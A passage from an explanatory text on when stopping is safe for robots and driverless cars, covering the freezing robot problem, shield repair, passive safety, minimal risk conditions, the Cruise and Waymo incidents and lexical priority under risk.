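### The freezing robot problem

A pillar stays where it is, but a robot in a crowd also has to predict where people will go. Suppose a corridor is 2.4 metres wide, and a person half a metre wide is walking towards the robot with her centre 0.4 metres from the left wall. For each second it looks ahead, the planner allows for her drifting another 0.3 metres to either side. It therefore expects the free space beside her after t seconds to be at least

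2.4 − (0.65 + 0.3t) = 1.75 − 0.3t metres

That leaves 1.45 metres one second ahead, which is plenty for a robot half a metre wide, but only 0.25 metres five seconds ahead. A planner that accepts only complete safe paths finds none, so the robot waits. With one person, the wait ends because the predicted gap widens as she comes closer. In a steady stream of people, somebody is always five seconds away, so the robot never sets off.

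Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause drew attention to this freezing robot problem in 2010. *Safe and Interpretable Autonomous Systems Design* (Cai, 2021) lists it among the main difficulties in designing how robots make decisions around others.

More accurate predictions solve only part of the problem. Suppose the planner correctly predicts that three people will walk abreast down the corridor, evenly spaced. The gaps between them are about 0.2 metres wide, so a planner that treats the people as moving obstacles still finds no path. In a real corridor, people would probably move over when they noticed the robot, as they do for each other. Trautman and Krause proposed predicting everybody's movements jointly, including how people and the robot make room for one another. The planner can then find a path that exists only because others will cooperate.

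Models called interacting Gaussian processes capture some of the way people react, but Cai notes that they don't guarantee performance. Another approach, planning for several possible futures while keeping a safe path in reserve, tends to be overcautious. A third models everyone as players in a game, which requires comparing combinations of moves, and ten people with five possible moves each have nearly ten million combinations.

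Joint prediction also makes the robot depend on people stepping aside. The robot can rely on this to make progress, just as it relies on the doorway repeatedly becoming clear, but its braking rule should not assume either, or a distracted pedestrian may get hurt.

### When two cars wait for each other

Cooperation can fail even if everyone's priorities are known. In one of Cai's examples, debris blocks car Y's side of the road while car X approaches from the other direction. Y can wait or break a traffic rule by passing the debris on the wrong side. X can keep its current speed or accelerate. The two cars rank their requirements differently, and a car scores higher when it satisfies more important ones.

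| | Y waits | Y passes the debris |
|---|---|---|
| **X drives on** | X: 6, Y: 3 | X: 6, Y: 6 |
| **X accelerates** | X: 7, Y: 3 | X: 0, Y: 0 |

There are two Nash equilibria, combinations in which neither car can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, X drives on and Y passes, and in the other, X accelerates and Y waits. If X expects the first and Y expects the second, X leaves room that Y doesn't use. If each expects the other to give way, they collide. Cai suggests that the cars either communicate or follow a common convention.

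*Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) develops such a convention for a whole road network. The roads are grids of squares with traffic lights at the intersections. The cars move in steps, and every car follows the same protocol at each step.

1. The cars establish a turn order. Of two cars driving the same way on the same road, the one ahead goes first.
2. Each car picks an intended action from a ranked list of rules, in which safety and traffic law come before progress.
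3. If a car wants to change lanes and would get in the way of a car beside or behind it, it sends that car a request. The car that has gone the most steps without making progress wins, and ID numbers break ties.
4. The winner may change lanes if doing so is safe. A car that receives a request and loses must brake.

### How the protocol guarantees safety and progress

Every car's fallback action is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. The safety proof uses the invariant that, at the start of each step, every car can take its fallback action without hitting anything. The protocol permits only actions that avoid a collision now and leave every car's fallback safe. The invariant therefore still holds at the next step, and by induction no car ever collides, however dense the traffic is.

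Cars that never moved would also satisfy this theorem, so Cai and colleagues prove separately that every car reaches its destination. A car that keeps yielding to others will eventually have waited the longest, and then it gets to go. The proof then works backwards from the exits, road by road: the car nearest an exit can leave, which makes room for the next car.

This argument breaks down if the roads form a loop and every car in it is waiting for the car ahead. To exclude that case, Cai and colleagues limit the traffic to

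N < M − 1

where N is the number of cars in the whole network and M is the number of squares in its smallest loop, not counting intersections. If the smallest loop has 20 squares, the theorem covers at most 18 cars. Adding more streets doesn't raise the limit unless the smallest loop gets longer, so the condition is far stricter than real traffic would allow. Cai and colleagues describe it as conservative because it covers the worst possible combination of positions and destinations.

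They also simulated 100 runs of 250 steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the condition permits. There were no collisions or deadlocks. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, 36% in a small grid of city blocks and 43% in a large one. New cars kept entering during the runs, so some may have run out of time. The simulations suggest that loops seldom fill up at these densities, but the runs were too short to show that every car would eventually arrive.

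### When one driver ignores the contract

Both theorems assume that every car follows the protocol, that messages always arrive, and that no pedestrians or cyclists are on the road. If one driver breaks the protocol, the theorems no longer apply, but how much protection is lost depends on what that driver does.

Suppose a driver stops on a single-lane road and never moves again. The cars behind can all brake in time, so the safety argument still holds, but none reaches its destination. Progress therefore depends on everyone's cooperation even when safety doesn't.

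Other violations also break the safety proof. In the simulations, a car moves at most three squares per step, and braking reduces its speed by one square per step each step. From top speed, it rolls 2 + 1 = 3 more squares before it stops. If one car follows another at top speed and both brake at once, each rolls three squares and the gap between them stays the same. But if the car in front stops dead, perhaps because it has hit a wall, the car behind needs three empty squares to avoid a crash, and the protocol doesn't require that gap. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Rules of the Road*, a poster about the project, that other drivers can even deliberately make safety impossible.

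A designer could require the larger gap, which would protect against more violations but leave room for fewer cars. No gap protects against everything, since a driver can also swerve into the car from the side.

Even when the contract fails, it can help establish who was at fault. Cai defines an action as blameworthy if it breaks the car's own guarantee, which makes another car's assumption false and causes an unwanted situation such as a collision. This definition requires every car's guarantees to match what the others assume. The journal version, *Rules of the Road* (2023), also describes assigning blame as a benefit of the contract. Blame may discourage violations, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for a car that has been hit.

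Under Cai's proposed axioms for road behaviour, a car in a deadlock may also break a traffic law if that lets it get moving again safely. The axioms therefore rank safety first, avoiding deadlock second and traffic law third.

### Repairing a shield when an assumption fails

Unlike a shield for safety alone, a shield based on a GR(1) specification keeps the delivery robot out of the storeroom. But its winning region, the set of states from which the robot can satisfy the specification, depends on assumptions about the environment. If one of these assumptions is false, the shield may block every action or permit a dangerous one.

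Georgescu and colleagues repair the specification while the system runs. Their method has five steps.

1. A monitor compares each new state with the assumptions. When it detects a violation, it pauses the system.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow everything that has happened so far. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples.
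3. A synthesis tool checks whether the system can still satisfy all its guarantees. If it can, the guarantees stay as they are.
4. Otherwise, the tool produces a counterstrategy. The learning program weakens the guarantees until this counterstrategy no longer defeats them. It tries smaller changes first and may need several rounds.
5. The tool computes the new winning region and a new shield.

A false assumption doesn't necessarily make a goal unattainable, so the method gives up guarantees only after the tool has established that the system can't keep them all. The engineers can also see which formulas changed.

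Georgescu and colleagues prove that the new specification is realizable and that the system can continue from its current state. However, the method can only weaken assumptions and guarantees. The published algorithm has no step that restores a goal, so a single faulty sensor reading could permanently remove one. The method also requires the system to be able to pause, and the repair can take a long time if the specification is large.

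Only a false safety assumption can trigger a repair. In an extended version of the mine pump, high water must always eventually go down. Since the pump has to stay off when there is methane, this requires assuming that the air is infinitely often free of methane for two steps in a row. As with the doorway, a monitor can't establish that such an assumption is false, but it can warn the operators after a long wait.

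### The mine pump and the submarine

For the ordinary mine pump, the repair deletes the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. The tool then reports that no controller can satisfy both the pumping rule and the methane rule. Georgescu and colleagues consider pumping near methane highly dangerous, so they keep the methane rule and add the exception for methane to the pumping rule.

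In the experiment, a learning program controlled the pump and tried to minimize its penalties for switching the pump, using electricity at a changing price and letting the water get high. It trained for 200,000 steps in a mine where the original assumption was true, and was then tested in one where it was false. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds.

| Controller | Average cost in the test | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules |
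|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 1,018 | 100% |
| Learner without a shield | 672 | 0% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | 747 | 0% |
| Learner with the self-repairing shield | 765 | 100% |

The fixed shield failed in the test because it let the learner's action through whenever no action satisfied both rules. The self-repairing shield obeyed the repaired rules, and its cost was about 25% lower than the fixed controller's. Two other learning methods, which limit violations during training instead of blocking actions, obeyed the rules in only about 1% of the test runs. No learner had a shield with the repaired rules from the start, so the results don't show how much the delay in discovering them affected performance.

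The second experiment used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The submarine must never run out of oxygen, and it should keep rescuing divers at each of four depths. It moves four units of depth per step and holds up to 64 units of oxygen. The designers assumed that it uses one unit of oxygen per step underwater. In the test, it began to use two per step once the supply fell to 48.

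The repair kept the safety rule and dropped only the two liveness goals that conflicted with it, which were to rescue the deepest divers, at 68 and 92. At two units per step, a full tank lasts 32 steps. A trip to a depth of 68 and back takes 34 steps, and a trip to 92 takes 46, so the submarine can no longer make either safely. It can still reach the divers at 24 and 44.

| Controller | Average score in the test | Runs without oxygen failure |
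|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | 0 | 0% |
| Shield based on the original assumption | 0 | 0% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 75.6 | 100% |
| Self-repairing shield | 58.8 | 100% |
| Two methods that limit violations in training | 20.0 and 22.5 | 100% |

With only five random seeds, the standard errors for the two successful shields were 13.9 and 20.4, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The two methods without shields never ran out of oxygen, but they had learned to behave so cautiously that they scored far lower.

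The full specification already contained a variable for faster oxygen use, along with assumptions that it would never be switched on. To make the repair, the program only had to delete one of these assumptions and didn't have to discover a new law of oxygen use. A failure that the designers hadn't provided for at all would be a harder test.

### A reachable goal is not a reached goal

Neither experiment measured whether the system achieved its recurring goals. For the mine pump, success meant obeying the two safety rules, and for the submarine it meant never running out of oxygen. Georgescu and colleagues explain that the shield can't enforce the rescues, so the submarine could stay near the surface forever.

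The rewards are supposed to make the learner pursue the goals, but this works only if the rewards match the goals. If the delivery robot gets more reward for saving battery power than for delivering parcels, it may learn to stay in the mail room.

A designer who needs a guarantee can add a counter to the shield. If the robot goes too many steps without a delivery, the shield hands control to the strategy that the synthesis tool computed, then returns it to the learner after the next delivery. Because the shield has kept the robot in the winning region, that strategy will succeed as long as the assumptions hold, so the robot can't stay in the mail room forever if the doorway keeps clearing. The robot may deliver less efficiently while the strategy is in control, much as the fixed pump controller performed worse than the learner.

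## When is stopping a safe choice?

Shields, safety filters and halting monitors all stop the robot as a last resort, when no other permitted action remains. If stopping does no harm, putting safety first only delays the robot's task. But if the delivery robot brakes just behind a blind corner, a porter coming round it with a loaded trolley could get hurt, even though the robot did nothing its rules forbid. Whether a stop is safe depends on where the robot stands, how long it stays there and who needs the space.

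### At rest before the collision

No robot can guarantee that nobody will ever run into it, so roboticists often prove something weaker. A robot has passive safety if it is at rest whenever a collision happens. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved this for a broad class of controllers, using a theorem prover that handles both the robot's decisions and its continuous motion. If v is the robot's speed and d its distance from an obstacle, the property is

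G (v ≠ 0 ⇒ d > 0)

In their model, an obstacle can move in any direction at any speed up to V. The robot makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. It may always brake at its full rate b, and a stationary robot may always stay where it is. It may choose a new curve and accelerate at a rate A only if its distance from every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V))

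The first term is the robot's braking distance, and the second is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The third allows for the time until the next decision, during which the robot may gain speed that it must then lose. A robot that follows this rule always has room to stop, so if it finds no new safe curve, it can brake along the current one.

If everybody on the floor followed passive safety, nobody would collide. But trolleys and trains can't stop immediately, and passive safety lets a robot brake to a halt directly in front of them. A train travelling at 40 metres per second and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs more than a kilometre to stop. Mitsch, Quesel and Platzer point out in *From Safety to Guilty & from Liveness to Niceness* that under the norm behind passive safety, whoever was still moving is to blame, even when a robot has stopped right in front of a train.

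Passive friendly safety excludes such stops. It requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid the collision too. If an obstacle reacts within τ seconds and can brake at a rate of at least b′, the stationary robot must be further away from it than

V²/(2b′) + τV

A moving robot has to add this distance to the one above. Suppose the delivery robot drives at 1 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², accelerates at 1 m/s² and decides every 0.1 seconds. The porter's trolley moves at 1.5 m/s, and the porter takes one second to react, then brakes at 1 m/s².

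| Requirement | Distance the robot needs before it may accelerate |
|---|---|
| Never hit anything that stands still | 0.41 m |
| Passive safety | 1.38 m |
| Passive friendly safety | 4.01 m |

The third distance is almost three times the second, so a robot that follows the stricter rule will wait more often and travel more slowly in a busy building.

A parked robot satisfies passive safety by staying parked, but it may not satisfy the stricter rule, passive friendly safety, because it may already be too close to the corner. In that case it can only comply by moving. Mitsch and colleagues therefore have to assume in their proof that the robot starts far enough away.

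"The porter could still have stopped" is also a different kind of statement from G ¬collision, because it is about other possible runs, which no single trace contains. A monitor can still check it if the designer's figures for the porter's speed, reactions and brakes are right, because the distance formula turns it into a condition on the present state.

Stopping can also make things worse for a person approaching the robot from behind. A passively safe robot brakes in this situation, which gives the person less time to swerve. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define another variant, passive orientation safety, in which the robot is responsible only for what is in front of it and to its sides. It can then curve away from the person instead of braking.

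### What counts as a minimal risk condition

Engineers of driverless cars have their own term, "minimal risk condition", for the state a car should reach when it can't finish its trip. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss. The car reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance after a breakdown or when it leaves the area it was built for. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), from a European glossary, has much the same definition.

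These definitions do not require the risk to be the smallest possible. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, stresses this point and adds that SAE J3016, which defines the industry's terms for automated driving, disclaims any safety scope. The standard summarised in ASN's *Systèmes de transport intelligents* sets minimum requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a stop in a straight line and a stop within the lane, both of which can leave a car standing in traffic.

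Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) asks whether a stop in a live lane should count at all, and separates two ideas that J3016 combines. The *attainable* condition is the best a given car can reach with its driving system. The *expected* condition is what a working driving system should achieve in that car on that road.

| What happened | Attainable | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
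| A blizzard blocks a narrow road | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A collision with a deer destroys key sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

In the third case, the car can't tell whether its way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best choice left, but the driving system has still failed, because the rest of the car works and there is a shoulder to stop on. If the minimal risk condition were whatever state the car manages to reach, every car that can brake would always meet the requirement.

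The same essay recommends ranking stopping places, from an active lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a car park. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025) has since provided an industry taxonomy and definitions, but a car can't choose where to stop from a taxonomy alone.

### The car that should have stayed where it was

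On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human driver had knocked her into its lane. The car stopped with her underneath. It then moved off again to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her along. Koopman reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports commissioned by Cruise, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes.

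| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.7 | The pedestrian stops in the lane next to the car's, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She enters the driverless car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| 0 | The driverless car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
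| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the software into a degraded mode, and the car slows down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. If her body had not caused the wheel slip, the car might have gone on for 30 metres.

The technical report identified no hardware or software fault. The software took the crash for a side impact, and its rule after a side impact was to move out of traffic. Following that rule caused a far worse injury. The car had already been stopped for a twentieth of a second, and the harmless option was to stay stopped.

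The side of the road is normally a better place to stop than the lane, but this case shows that the movement to get there must be checked like any other. Stanford's expected condition would take into account a person under the car, since she is part of the driving environment. The car's software couldn't do this because it hadn't identified her. Its lidar didn't cover the area close to the bumper, and although a side camera showed her legs throughout, the software never classified them.

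Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds and could see that somebody had been hit, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman thinks it plausible that public criticism of earlier cars for blocking traffic influenced the decision to make cars pull over automatically. If so, the designers created a danger by adjusting the rule to keep cars from blocking traffic.

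The car could also have avoided the crash itself by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. Before that, while she was crossing in front of it, the car more than doubled its speed because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. A controller with passive safety instead assumes that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to V. But if cars assumed this about everyone on the pavement, city traffic would slow to a crawl.

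California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. By then Cruise had met the regulators several times, and the department said Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging at their first meeting. Koopman considers that omission, more than the crash, the main reason the company had to shut down its service. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### Cars that should have moved

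Earlier criticism of Cruise had been about cars that stood still. In August 2023, a long line of its cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district. Koopman also mentions numerous incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews, which had strained relations between Cruise and the city before the October crash. The stationary cars did not break the rule against collisions, but the harm fell on people elsewhere who were waiting for help.

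The largest standstill involved driverless cars from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off its traffic lights. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. At least three hindered the emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

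Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everybody has to stop and then cross in turn. They crossed more than 7,000 such junctions on the day of the power cut. Occasionally, though, a car sends a remote operator a request to confirm that crossing is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the cars waited in the road.

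A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 20 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 1,500 cars each send one request every two hours, or 12.5 a minute in total. If a power cut makes each car send one every ten minutes, the total rises to 150 a minute, and the queue at first grows by 110 cars a minute.

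Each car stopped and requested help when it couldn't determine how to proceed, which is a sensible rule for one car. A lone car that waits 30 seconds at a junction does little harm. The rule fails when hundreds of cars stop for the same reason, because they all wait for the same operators and block the same streets. A proof that stopping is safe for a single robot therefore doesn't apply to a fleet. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that an earthquake or a flood could stop hundreds of cars just when ambulances need the roads.

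By Stanford's standard, most of these stops were failures. The cars' wheels, brakes and steering worked, so a better driving system could have crossed the junction or at least parked at the kerb. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross dark junctions with less delay.

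At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. Waymo apologised and described changes to its software and its emergency hotline, but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more operators.

A day before that hearing, a gunman in Austin, Texas, had killed three people. Up to five driverless cars froze nearby as emergency crews drove to the scene. One stood across the road for nearly a minute until a police officer climbed in and moved it, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*. Again the cars avoided a collision but obstructed the rescue. Local ambulance officials said that the delay hadn't affected any patient. According to the same report, driverless cars had blocked traffic or ignored police directions in a quarter of the incidents reported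 in the city's database between July 2023 and June 2026. People report incidents selectively, so this figure doesn't measure how often an average car causes trouble.

Making the cars less hesitant in general wouldn't solve the problem. Federal agencies were also investigating Waymo because its cars had driven past school buses with extended stop arms more than 25 times. At least once, a remote operator had told the car to go. So relying on human confirmation can make a car stop for too long or fail to stop when it should.

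### From "don't hit anyone" to "get out of the way"

In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes, others had blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to recognise flares, smoke or traffic cones. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the agency called this inability a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The agency named no specific incidents in the letter, so outsiders can't check how often each kind of failure occurred. It planned to meet the developers by the end of the month to discuss solutions.

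At about the same time, Texas adopted rules that require operators to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan, as EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports. A California law lets emergency crews draw a geofence, a boundary on the digital map that driverless cars must respect.

Unlike "don't hit anyone", "clear the way for an ambulance" is a duty to act, like the mine pump's duty to pump. With a time limit, it could read

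G (ambulance ⇒ F[0,10] clear)

which is a safety property because of the deadline, yet a car that halts in the ambulance's path violates it after ten seconds. To obey the rule, the car may have to mount a kerb or enter a junction on red. A geofence has a similar effect on a car that is already inside when the crew draws the boundary, since that car must leave.

International rules don't yet fully address harmful stops. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but not all of them are in force yet. Draft Regulation 185 counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026 (United Nations notice, 2026).

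The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an amendment to one of the draft's tables that replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is more accurate, since it means only that the risk is lower than before.

Manufacturers have to report when a car fails to reach the condition. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to reword that rule, notes that the text doesn't require such a report if the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, or if a conflict occurs on the way there. The draft also doesn't define an unsafe stopping place. A car that stops in front of a fire station therefore hasn't failed under this rule, though another reporting duty might still apply.

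### What stopping does to other machines

A factory arm comes closest to being harmless when it stops. It is bolted to the floor, its brakes hold it in position without power, and a fence usually keeps people away. ISO 10218 (revised in 2025), the main international safety standard for industrial robots, uses three stop categories from an older standard for electrical machinery. Category 0 cuts the power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power. Category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on.

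The categories exist because cutting the power isn't always best, even for an arm. A gripper that depends on power may drop what it's holding, and an arm that has pinned someone against a bench will keep them pinned when its brakes lock.

A walking robot makes the difference between stopping and cutting the power much larger. Suppose a humanoid weighs 60 kilograms and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres when it falls. The fall releases

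60 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 470 joules

A wheeled robot of the same weight rolling at 1 metre per second has only 30 joules of kinetic energy. An emergency button that cuts the humanoid's power can therefore injure the person it was meant to protect. Kneeling or sitting down is safer, but it takes time, power and working balance control, all of which may be missing in an emergency. In 2025, an ISO committee began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

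| Machine | What happens if it stops | A better fallback, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm | Usually nothing, unless it holds a load or a person | A controlled stop, with a way to free somebody by hand |
| Car in a live lane | Other drivers must brake or swerve, and ambulances may get stuck | Park off the road, once the way there is known to be clear |
| Aeroplane | It can't stop in the air | Circle, then land before the fuel runs out |
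| Walking robot | It can stand still, but falls if the power fails | Kneel or sit down |
| Surgical robot | The instrument stays where it is in the patient | Freeze for a moment, then let the surgeon take over |
| Ventilator | The patient may suffocate | A backup machine or a nurse with a hand pump |
| Rescue robot | A trapped person keeps waiting, and the robot may block the tunnel | Back out, or carry on with fewer functions |

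The distance formula for passive friendly safety quantifies the second row. If other drivers approach at 50 km/h, need 1.5 seconds to react and brake at 6 m/s², they must be able to see the stationary car from about 37 metres away. At 100 km/h, the distance rises to 106 metres. Stopping on a straight city street may therefore be acceptable, but stopping behind a bend on a country road is not.

For several of these machines, the fallback is a small task with its own goal, such as reaching the runway or the kerb. Even when safety ranks above liveness, an aeroplane must still reach some goal in time if something goes wrong, or it will crash. The designer can let it miss its original destination but must guarantee that it reaches the emergency one. Like any guarantee of progress, this depends on conditions such as a clear path, enough fuel or battery, and assumptions about what other people will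 do. The controller must also start the fallback while it can still finish it, so an aircraft needs a fuel reserve, not just a rule to land when the tank is nearly empty.

### A safety system that tries not to interfere

One successful safety system for aircraft reportedly has a ranking that looks upside down. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes over a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground, for example because the pilot has passed out or lost track of the altitude. Its designers are said to have ranked three requirements in this order:

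1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the pilot.
3. Avoid collisions.

The first requirement means that the system must not endanger the aircraft, for instance by pulling up because of a sensor fault. Surprisingly, the system's purpose comes last. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a system that interrupted them would be dangerous in combat and annoying in training. Pilots would stop trusting it and switch it off, so it could not prevent crashes.

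In a hypothetical example, a cautious version of a crash-avoidance system prevents 98% of crashes when it is on, but pilots turn it off on half their flights, so it prevents only 49% overall. A restrained version that prevents 90% and stays on all the time would prevent far more crashes.

The system keeps the second and third requirements from clashing by acting very late. It continually predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a digital map of the terrain and intervenes only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Then it rolls the wings level and climbs at about 5 g. For a rough idea of the margins, take an aircraft that dives at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second. Gravity uses up part of the pull, which leaves about 4 g to bend the path upwards, along a circle with a radius of

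250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,590 metres

The aircraft then loses 1,590 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres before it flies level, not counting the height lost during the roll. The aircraft descends 125 metres every second, so a system that acted two seconds sooner would keep the pilot out of another 250 metres of airspace.

The US Air Force introduced the system on the F-16 in 2014 and credits it with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, it recovered an aircraft whose trainee pilot had lost consciousness in a hard turn. The number of rescues shows that the third requirement's low rank did little to stop the system from meeting it. That number doesn't measure how often the system intervened unnecessarily, which was the subject of the second requirement.

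Unlike most robots, the system also has a trained pilot, who flies the aircraft until the last moment and usually avoids the ground without help. A delivery robot that ranked "don't interrupt the planner" above "don't hit people" would have no such person to prevent collisions. But robots can use the same method of delaying the intervention until the last moment at which it still works, so that it rarely interferes with normal operation. A shield that blocks only actions leading out of the winning region works on the same principle.

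### Guards that workers remove

Factory workers also switch off protection that obstructs their work. Many machines have a guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. In 2006, the association of Germany's statutory accident insurers published a survey of safety specialists, mostly about metalworking machines. The specialists estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices, permanently or from time to time. They based this estimate on what they knew or suspected, so the true share could be higher or lower.

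Workers usually bypass guards for practical reasons. Someone who is setting up a machine or clearing a jam may need to watch the tool while it moves, and an interlock that prevents all movement while the guard is open makes that impossible. Taping down the switch solves the problem in seconds. A formal proof that the guard enforces its safety property assumes that nobody disables it. The more often the machine stops without good reason, the less likely that assumption is to hold.

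Standards now treat a worker defeating an interlock as partly a design problem. Under ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, designers should consider why people might defeat a device and remove the motive where they can. One common solution is a mode in which the machine can run with the guard open, but only slowly and only while the worker holds down a button. This exposes the worker to a small risk but avoids the larger risk of a fast machine with no guard.

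The same pressure applies to robots that stop as a fallback. If the delivery robot freezes in a doorway every morning, the staff will learn to shove it aside, restart it without looking or ask the supplier to widen its tolerances. A designer who counts only the collisions that extra stops prevent will overestimate their benefit, because some of those stops will lead people to turn the protection off.

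## Can the ordering be absolute when every action carries risk?

A planner with a hard requirement such as G ¬collision divides plans into those that satisfy it and those that break it. In a real building, no plan is certain to satisfy it. Somebody may run round a corner into the delivery robot's path as it drives to a desk, or trip over it while it waits in the mail room. Suppose driving to the desk carries a collision risk of one in a billion, and waiting for the same length of time carries a risk of 0.9 in a billion. A strict lexicographic ordering first compares each plan's collision probability p, and counts undelivered parcels only if two plans have exactly the same p.

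The robot therefore waits, and it never sets off as long as the risks stay the same. The trip would cause one extra collision in ten billion attempts, and no number of delivered parcels can justify that. Even a parcel of insulin can't justify it, unless the designer ranks a missed dose as high as a collision.

With the epoxy floor, plans often tied on safety, so the planner could choose between them by the number of parcels. When we measure safety by the probability p of breaking a safety rule, two plans almost never tie exactly, so the goal almost never affects the choice. A hard constraint of p = 0 doesn't help, because every plan carries some risk and the planner would reject them all, including waiting.

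### Absolute rules in moral philosophy

Absolutist moral theories forbid certain kinds of act whatever good they would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how such a theory should treat an act that only might be of the forbidden kind. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that the same problem affects every theory in which one reason outranks any amount of some good. He considers three answers:

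- **Zero risk tolerance:** the rule forbids an act if there is any chance that it is of the forbidden kind.
- **Maximal risk tolerance:** the rule forbids an act outright only if it is certain to be of that kind. Otherwise, enough good can justify it.
- **Risk threshold:** the rule forbids an act outright if the probability exceeds some value t between 0 and 1. Below t, enough good can justify it.

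Huemer tests these answers on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. No court is completely certain of guilt, so zero tolerance would end criminal punishment. Maximal tolerance would make the rule pointless, because hardly anyone's innocence is completely certain either. A robot with maximal tolerance could take a blind corner with a 50% chance of hitting somebody if it had enough parcels to deliver.

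In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends absolutism against this criticism. He shows that a lexicographic rule doesn't forbid everything, because even when every option carries some risk, it permits the one that does best on the top rank. But he acknowledges that even the slightest prospect of doing right then takes priority over any prospect of doing good, including a certain one. He justifies this by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not committing certain wrongs. This is plausible in his main example, where torturing a child would make everybody else happy. It is harder to see why a delivery should lose its value because the robot took a one-in-a-billion risk of hitting someone and hit nobody.

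### Small risks that add up

A threshold avoids both extremes, but it can permit each of two acts on its own and forbid doing both. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney retells an example from Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can stop them only by shooting them. Your moral theory tells you to kill a deliberate attacker but forbids killing someone who doesn't know what he is doing, and you aren't sure which either skier is.

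Suppose that the threshold is 10% and that each skier, independently, has a 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is below the threshold, so you ought to shoot each skier. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.91² ≈ 17%

so you ought not to shoot both.

This breaks Huemer's principle that if it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, it should be right to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which the acts interact, such as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. The principle applies to the skiers because shooting one doesn't change anything about the other.

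A robot repeats its acts far more often. If each trip carries a collision risk of one in a million and the trips are independent, the chance of at least one collision in n trips is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ

| Number of trips | Chance of at least one collision |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
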